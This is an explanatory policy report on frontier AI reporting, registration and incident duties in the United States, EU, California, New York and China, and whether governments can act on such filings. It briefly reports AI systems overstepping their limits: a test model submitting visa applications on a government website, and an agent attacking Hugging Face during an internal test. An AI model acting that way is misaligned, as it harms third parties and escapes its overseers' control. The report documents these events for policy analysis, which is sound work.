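# Do frontier AI reporting and registration duties give governments information they can act on?

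## What reporting duties are and when a report can change a decision

Reporting and registration duties for frontier AI legally require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to tell a government, and sometimes the public, what they are training, what their models can do, how they try to keep the models from causing serious harm, and what has gone wrong. China, the United States, the European Union and several American states have adopted them since 2022. These duties are lighter than licensing or inspection, since the company sends information and the law often leaves open what officials do with it.

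A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI systems can currently do. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, though each law defines the term differently. Most definitions rest at least partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A reporting threshold is the level of compute, revenue or harm above which a duty applies. One common compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. Legislators use compute as a rough stand-in for capability because a company can estimate it before it has a finished model to test.

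The case for mandatory reporting begins with the fact that developers know much more about their models than governments do. Officials can learn about a model on public sale from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, according to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Staff may run versions without the public product's refusal training and content filters, and may give them access to company code or let them launch training runs. Unless the company or an employee discloses such a system, a regulator has no reliable way to learn that it exists. Kwon and Casper also note that an agency needs facts about a model to establish that the law covers it, but often cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has established coverage.

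This information gap has already affected legislation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models that now have their own chapter of duties. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), lists four ways to give regulators more information: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also accept that governments need better information. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, for example, calls for governments to be able to see how frontier capabilities are changing and for public institutions that can evaluate them. But a company may well prefer disclosure to stricter rules, so its support is weak evidence that disclosure works.

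### Five kinds of duty

Registration, or filing, puts a company, a model or a service on a government list. Under New York's RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper describe it, large frontier developers must file a statement with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. In China, providers of many public-facing AI services file before launch. Officials learn from a register whom to ask, but not necessarily what to ask about. New York's register identifies developers but not the systems they run internally.

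Developers send the government a training-run notification when a model crosses a compute threshold or is about to, so it can arrive well before release. The standard example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. According to Kolt and colleagues, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order did not specify precisely what the reports had to contain.

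Model documentation is a fuller and usually confidential file on a particular model. In the EU, companies send it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, which elaborates the AI Act's duties, requires a company to submit a detailed report when it places a model in the Act's strictest class on the market, and to update the report when the model's capabilities change materially. The company decides which changes are material. For internal use of models, California and New York require only a confidential quarterly summary of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper stress that the state agencies do not receive the underlying evaluation data.

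A developer publishes a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and adds a transparency report when it releases a new model. Both documents are public, so officials see them at the same time as the press. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, noted that the bill required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but set no particular standards for these disclosures.

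Developers file incident reports after an event. California gives them 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the law also lets members of the public use the same channel. The California statute, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response, and warns that mechanisms that conflate the three may be too broad to act on.

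Besides these duties, some companies have made voluntary promises, which they can change when they choose. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded a commitment by Anthropic to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety scale. It also recorded a weaker commitment by Google DeepMind, which "aims to share information" about models that pose unmitigated material risk.

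### What a report is worth

Information is decision-relevant when an official would choose differently depending on its content. Kolt and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for categories of information that would help governments and others decide how to respond. Under the stricter meaning, a filing that is accurate, detailed and new to its reader is still not decision-relevant if the official would have done the same thing whatever it contained.

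Decision theory offers a way to measure this. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health modelling, defines the expected value of information as the expected benefit from learning more about unknown quantities, for instance through a lower chance of a wrong decision. It equals the expected loss when the decision-maker must choose without the information, minus the expected loss when the choice can depend on it. A 1968 paper by Matheson, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, calculated the value of several kinds of analysis for a company preparing a bid. Knowing its own costs perfectly in advance would have raised the bid's expected value from $281,250 to $291,667, which was not enough to justify paying $20,000 for the information. Matheson concluded that an analysis gets its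 value from its influence on the decision it serves.

Suppose an official can either halt a model's release or allow it. In this example with invented numbers, the model has a 5% probability of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes 1,000 units of harm. Halting prevents all of that harm but causes a loss of 100 units through delay and lost benefits. Without a report, allowing release has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, compared with 100 for halting, so the official allows it. Halting becomes the better choice only when the probability of danger exceeds 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

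Suppose a duty produces a report that flags 80% of dangerous models and, wrongly, 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after a flag is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

That is well over 10%, so the official halts the release. Flags occur 13.5% of the time, and the resulting halts add 13.5 units to the expected loss. The report misses one dangerous model in five, which adds another 0.05 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 10 units. The expected loss is 23.5 units with the report and 50 without it, so the report is worth 26.5 units.

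A weaker report flags 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A flag then raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 7%, which is still below the 10% threshold. The official allows release whether or not the model is flagged, so the report carries some information but has no value for this decision. With these numbers, a flag can matter only if it is more than about 2.1 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, because the odds of danger have to rise from 1:19 to 1:9. The ratio is 8 for the strong report and 1.5 for the weak one.

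The result also depends on what the official can do. Suppose the official could also order extra safeguards, which cost 30 and remove half the harm. This order would be worthwhile once the probability of danger passed 6%, so the weak report would now change a decision and be worth about 1.4 units. A reassuring report can also change a decision. If the official had started from a 15% probability of danger, the default would have been to halt the release. A clean result from the strong report would have lowered that probability to below 4%, and the official would have allowed the release.

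The report has this value only if the agency acts on it. If the agency follows up only one flag in four, chosen at random, the strong report is worth 26.5 / 4, or about 6.6. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of methods for evaluating health technologies, describes an approach by Fenwick and colleagues that separates the value of better information from the value of better implementation. It compares cases in which each is either perfect or at its current level. In this example, a perfect report would be worth 11.25 if the agency still acted on one flag in four, while the existing, imperfect report would be worth 26.5 if the agency acted on every flag. Improving the agency's follow-up would therefore add far more value in this example than improving the report.

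### From a fact to a decision

The example works only if several steps succeed, and any of them can fail in practice. The duty must cover the fact, the company must report it truthfully and in time, and someone able to judge the report must read it and have the power to act on it.

Coverage fails when the dangerous model, or the fact that would reveal its danger, falls outside the legal definitions. For example, California's and New York's laws both attach duties to "extensive" internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that neither defines the term. Coverage can also begin too late for a report to tell a government anything new. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of reportable incident in the state laws require actual harm. One requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars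 in damage, which any government would learn about without a report.

A report loses much of its value if it is inaccurate or late. If developers suppress half the flags that dangerous models should have raised, and false alarms stay the same, the strong report's value falls from 26.5 to 8.5. If developers suppress no flags but the report arrives after half the harm has happened, its value falls to 6.5. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state law for checking whether a company's summaries match its operations.

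Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the security to protect sensitive information, the technical competence to draw conclusions from it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Competence matters because an official who cannot tell a rigorous evaluation from a poor one does not know whether to act on a report's warning. The agency that receives a report also may not be the one with the authority to act on it. Arnold and Llerena write that "Information is only as valuable as the actions it informs", and they worry about reports that sit in a state agency with limited powers.

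A report can change a decision only if all four conditions hold, so meeting one condition well does not make up for missing another. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 24% of the time, about the same rate as the agency that acts on one flag in four.

### Direct and indirect effects

A report has a direct effect when it changes a decision made by the official who receives it or by another official they pass it to. The decision could be to impose a ban, demand documents, have the government test the model, warn hospitals or banks, or leave a company alone. Good evidence of this would be a dated decision, an earlier report, and some record that the official relied on the report and had not already learned the same thing from the press or a private briefing.

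Evidence that a report changed a decision may exist without being public. The digest of SB 53 at CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California bills, lists incident reports and internal-use assessments among the filings exempt from the state's public records law. When filings are secret, a search that finds no changed decision can support only the claim that none is publicly known, not that none occurred. Reassurance is especially hard to trace, because an official who reads a report showing no problems and takes no action leaves little record.

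Defenders of reporting duties can fairly argue that the duties also work indirectly, by changing how companies behave. A company that must disclose its test results may run better tests. Kolt and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. This could work even if nobody in government read the reports, as long as developers believed that somebody might. But Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose results may discourage rigorous testing, and Arnold and Llerena say the same of duties that apply only once a company has chosen to assess a risk. Good evidence of an effect on conduct would be a practice that changed when the duty took effect, in the companies it covers and not in others, or internal records showing that a company made the change because of the duty. Publishing a framework is weak evidence, since several developers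 published theirs before any law required it.

A report can also affect decisions through liability. A prosecutor can later compare a statement made under a legal duty with the facts, and SB 53 provides for civil penalties, which the state's attorney general enforces. A lawsuit, settlement or corrected filing over a false statement would be evidence that the threat of liability is real. The law could deter false statements without any such case, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish this from a law that nobody enforces.

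Reports may also inform later legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy but delay leaves society exposed. On this account, SB 53 exists largely to generate evidence for better rules, an approach that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The law's final text replaced rulemaking by the attorney general with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Cal OES must also report to the Legislature every year from January 1, 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

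Evidence of this effect would be a bill, hearing or rule that draws on reported facts legislators could not have found elsewhere. The spread of the law itself is not enough. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's reporting duties had begun, so New York copied the statute without any filings to learn from.

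## US federal reporting of large training runs

President Biden introduced a federal duty to report frontier training in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The Commerce Department surveyed the companies and proposed permanent quarterly reporting before President Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### What the order required

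Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

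Companies had to report on current and planned training, model weights, the security around training runs and weights, red-team test results, and the safety measures they had taken in response to the tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued testing guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. During that period, a company that had never tested its model for biological risk therefore had no biological results to report.

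The order required reports on large computing clusters as well as on training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with fast internal networking, had to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days and 10^23 in under 17 minutes. Officials could therefore have used the cluster reports as a rough check on the training reports, for example by asking why a company with several such clusters had declared no training run.

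Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticised this use of a defence law because concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had helped to drive the order. That objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2, which names mostly security dangers. The Act also expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of the defence industrial base. Officials can inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony under the Act, so the government had legal means of checking what companies reported.

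### The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a proposed rule published that September in the Federal Register (2024), BIS wrote that it had collected information under the order and set out what companies that had "already submitted complete information" would need to do next. This is good evidence that companies reported. BIS did not disclose how many companies received the survey, how many answered it fully, or what they told the government.

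The proposed rule would have replaced the survey with quarterly reporting. Each covered company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to complete them, or seven days if they only needed clarifying. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

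Because BIS would have written its own questions after each notification, it could have followed up on a worrying answer, which a fixed form does not allow. However, BIS would not always have learned of a run before it started. A company that planned a run six months ahead would have notified BIS well in advance, but one that decided on a run on April 16, the day after a deadline, and started it in May would not have had to mention it until July 15. Its detailed answers could have arrived in mid-August or later, when the run might have been over.

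BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS described them all as well-resourced technology companies, so the paperwork was a weak reason to oppose the rule. BIS had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier, yet its estimate left open whether any company met the thresholds. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or the survey may have left the number unclear.

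The department invited comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the storage of data that it called "extremely sensitive". In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, objected to the use of compute thresholds. The rule's design partly met this objection, because BIS would use compute only to decide which companies to question, and the order required the department to keep the thresholds up to date. This does not help with dangerous models trained below the threshold, and how common they are depends on how closely compute tracks risk.

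BIS addressed confidentiality by citing the Defense Production Act, which bars publication of companies' answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. This protected companies from competitors but also prevented outsiders from judging the quality of the reports.

BIS said officials could use the information to decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, which models were reliable and secure enough for defence suppliers, and whether the country needed to invest in countering dangerous capabilities or the theft of models. A report could plausibly change each of these decisions. For example, a model might lose its place in a military system if the company protected its weights poorly. But section 4.2 gave the department no power to stop a training run or a release, so officials who learned of a dangerous capability could have stopped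 either only through another law or by persuasion.

In its September 2024 proposal to make the survey permanent, BIS did not name any decision that the survey answers had informed, though the proposal would have been a natural place to cite one. But this is only one document, and BIS could not lawfully publish the answers. Officials may still have used the answers, or described a use for them elsewhere.

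### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

The survey covered American companies, so it could not cover foreign developers renting American computers. To cover them, Biden used a separate emergency power over malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The reports would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers and keep records of names, addresses, payment sources and internet addresses. Biden notified Congress of these duties in a message printed as *House Document 118-75*. Commerce proposed a customer-identification rule in 2024.

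These reports would have come from a supplier with its own billing records, so they would have been harder for a developer to distort than a self-report. They would have missed foreign developers that trained on their own hardware or on another country's cloud.

### Revocation

Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction that the quarterly reporting rule was meant to carry out. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected the copy for its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

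The revocation did not make the survey answers public, because the Defense Production Act, not the order, made them confidential. Whatever Commerce did with the answers afterwards, they would soon have become outdated. BIS had said that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so companies must have been reporting much of the time on plans in early 2024. Officials can learn little from those answers about models that companies first planned in 2025 or 2026.

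In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to some frontier models. Disclosure is voluntary (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the order expressly prohibits licensing or preclearance (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Under it, officials might see a finished model shortly before release, whereas the Biden order had required companies to disclose their training plans.

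### The White House accord and the FTC's subpoenas

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House lists under SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

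According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the internal team and the auditor report to the board committee. An audit could therefore find a serious problem without any government official hearing of it. The accord may still help companies learn more about their own models, which would matter if a later law required them to share what they know.

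At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They set January 31, 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards and the target for a first board review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So in early December, the accord had not yet produced the audits that would show whether it works.

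The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made compulsory demands for information. News that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer harms came out one day after the signing (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had demanded documents about recent safety incidents. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to both companies, and the investigation began that summer.

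An investigator can subpoena exactly the records they need, and a company cannot decline as it could with a voluntary request. But the investigator has to know that there is something to ask about. The FTC was pursuing incidents that had already occurred, whereas under the Biden order officials would have learned about a model while its developer was still planning it. Any decision the FTC reaches will also be hard to credit to a reporting duty, since no federal duty to notify the government of training runs was in force when the FTC began its investigation.

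### Federal incident reporting and the bills in Congress

Federal officials acted on a company's report in October 2026, though the report concerned an incident, not a training run. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website in May and August. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had created that week, declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents as a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

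The link between report and response is unusually clear. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, says the incident prompted the task force's first action. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). However, Anthropic made this report before the task force declared reporting compulsory, and about five months after the first application. The case shows that officials can use incident information, but not that a legal duty brings it to them.

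It remains doubtful how binding the October declaration is. Citing a White House account, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a reporting system. On October 16, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary incident practices, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. On October 17, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration.

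By November officials had shifted their emphasis from threats to incentives. Michael reported progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At the same meeting, officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, as Shorouk News reported in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg. They argued that fear of enforcement discourages companies from sharing important information. However, limiting liability would also give companies less reason to prevent incidents.

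The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give the recipient of a report the power to act on it, which section 4.2 did not. Covered companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, in which an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside an internal test with an unreleased model. The department might therefore never have received a report of it.

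The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, revives the 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

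None of these bills had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills left House committees over the summer, but none reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Kill Switch bill was still in committee in late November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their new House caucus chair, Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch bill, is drafting another on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trump remains an obstacle because he has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

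## China's algorithm filing and generative AI registration

China has two registration systems for AI, both run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Under the older system, a company files details of an algorithm and may do so after launch. Under the newer one, a company offering generative AI to the public must satisfy officials before launch. The newer system therefore lets Chinese officials keep a model off the market, a power the Biden order did not give the Commerce Department.

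### Two systems built on the same articles

The CAC introduced algorithm filing in its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Under Article 24, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting the service. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI that generates or alters text, images, sound or video) extended the duty to companies that supply the technology to others. One model can therefore have two filings. Baidu, for example, filed ERNIE once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products.

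The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Article 17 repeats the existing duties to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a much larger change in practice, drawing on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers described a "dual registration system" in which algorithm filing remained largely a formality, but regulators had added a much harder procedure for public generative AI services, with officials testing the model themselves. One lawyer said that the practice had started first and that formal law might follow.

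Operators of apps that only call a registered model through a programming interface (API) register with a local internet office instead of going through the full national process. According to Mondaq's guide for companies, *企业AI备案了吗？*, a company that substantially retrains a registered model may need a full registration of its own. The public rules do not specify how much retraining would require this.

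### From application to launch

A Beijing company that has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot usually starts with the algorithm filing. It completes the filing online, entering its name, the form and field of the service, and the type of algorithm, and adding a self-assessment and a text for publication.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) uses the register's user manual to show that the CAC receives much more than it publishes. Companies must name each open-source or self-built dataset used in training, give its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must also upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual lists further sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks but does not show what information they require. Sheehan and Du found no sign that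 companies hand over the code itself, although some observers had assumed they did.

The public entry is usually a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo disclosed that the algorithm for its list of trending searches adds measures of search, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this.

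The company then applies for the generative AI registration through the CAC's Beijing office. Bit Wise lists the main attachments: a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also creates accounts for officials to test the chatbot before launch. If the officials dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes more than once. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run these tests or only forward the documents to Beijing, and some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing.

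Once officials accept the service, the provincial office announces it and the CAC adds it to a national list. The company must then display the model's name and registration number in the product. Beijing's internet office said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

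### What the tests measure

Companies prepare for registration using a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025. As a recommended standard, it is not legally binding in itself, but officials use it to support registration.

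| What the company tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Sensitive questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
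| Training data, by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The company must update its test questions at least monthly and its list of at least 10,000 keywords at least weekly, so the tests can keep up with changes in what the authorities want to suppress.

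A model could pass with high overall scores despite failing every question on one risk, such as separatism, and an official who saw only those scores would not know. The 500 questions that a model should refuse must include at least 20 on each of 17 political and discrimination risks. A model that answered all 20 questions on one of these risks, and refused everything else, would refuse 96% of the bank and would probably pass. If it also failed all 50 questions on the same risk in the first test's bank of 2,000, and passed the rest, it would still score 97.5% on that test.

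Companies run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside tester, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the 2024 draft, cites industry insiders who said that almost none had done so. Provincial offices often want more than the standard requires, so NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Bit Wise also notes that the draft tested single questions and answers and did not require red-teaming. A model could meet the benchmarks and still give a forbidden answer to a user who approached the subject indirectly, although companies must also monitor what users type.

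### What the register contains

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The newer generative AI register grew from 190 services in August 2024 to 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to regulator figures reported in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that use those services' models. More than 200 of the models registered by January 2026, about 30% of the national total, came from Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

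One company can register several services, and many models never reach the public, so these totals do not measure how many models or AI companies China has. The government publishes only successful registrations, so the totals also do not show how many applications officials turned down. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, and about 45% of them had registered. Bit Wise warns against treating the unregistered models as failures, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

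### Effects of the gate

Researchers have disagreed about whether the system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, wrote that regulators treated registration more like a licence, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for chatbots and other public services. They also indicate that formal refusals are hard to find because a company that does not pass can keep revising its model, which looks from outside like a long wait.

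Apple began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, to Chinese authorities in early 2025. That June, China suspended the review, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. While Apple waited, its Chinese competitors added AI features to their phones. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reported that the CAC announced Apple's registration on July 15, 2026, along with those of six other phone makers' services, including Huawei's and Samsung's. Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China*, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese version uses models from Alibaba and Baidu to comply with the country's rules.

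The registration requirement clearly delayed Apple's launch and influenced the product, but it is much less clear that anything in Apple's file did. Sostav gives no reason for the suspension. Officials may have found a fault in the service, or they may have held up an American company for reasons of trade or industrial policy, which they could have done without reading the file.

Enforcement campaigns also depend mainly on the registration requirement. In 2025 the CAC targeted unregistered models in a campaign against the abuse of AI. By that June, platforms working under the Shanghai internet office had removed more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A second campaign began in April 2026, with failure to register among its first targets. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products,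 according to Mondaq's guide for companies. That total covers several kinds of violation, so the number that had failed to register is uncertain.

An inspector looking for unregistered products needs the list of registered names and the number that each product must display, but not the datasets, keyword lists or self-assessments behind each registration.

The official counts suggest the second campaign brought companies into the system. The table shows average monthly additions, calculated from totals in Mondaq's guide, ABC Color and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

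| Period | New services per month | New apps and functions per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January–April 2026 | 30 | 24 |
| May–August 2026 | 61 | 50 |
| September–October 2026 | 67 | 112 |

Both rates roughly doubled after April. The campaign plausibly caused the increase, but faster approvals and the spread of AI products could explain part of it. Even if the campaign caused all of it, the figures would show that companies respond to the threat of removal, but not whether officials learned anything from the new files.

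### Effects of the information

The repeated rounds of testing are the best evidence that information changes officials' decisions. Officials make the company retrain a chatbot that answers political questions badly, and let it launch when it answers well. They get this information by using the model themselves. The company's duty to apply gives them the chance to do so, but its own report may contribute little.

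An official could still use the written file to notice a topic missing from a company's test questions, or to ask about an unusual source of training data. No decision based on such a detail is publicly known, though the files are secret. The files may also be inaccurate. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace training data are difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it.

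Preparing the file probably also changes how companies build models. To pass, a company has to filter its training data, write rules for its data labellers and maintain lists of forbidden words. Alibaba described similar safety work in a February 2024 white paper, and Bit Wise found that the white paper's outline resembled the draft standard. The resemblance suggests that registration influenced Alibaba's work, but Chinese internet companies already had to control content before generative AI, so Alibaba might have done much of this work without a registration duty.

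Officials have also acted on information from outside the files. In June 2025 the Shanghai internet office summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, after the characters produced vulgar content that any user could see.

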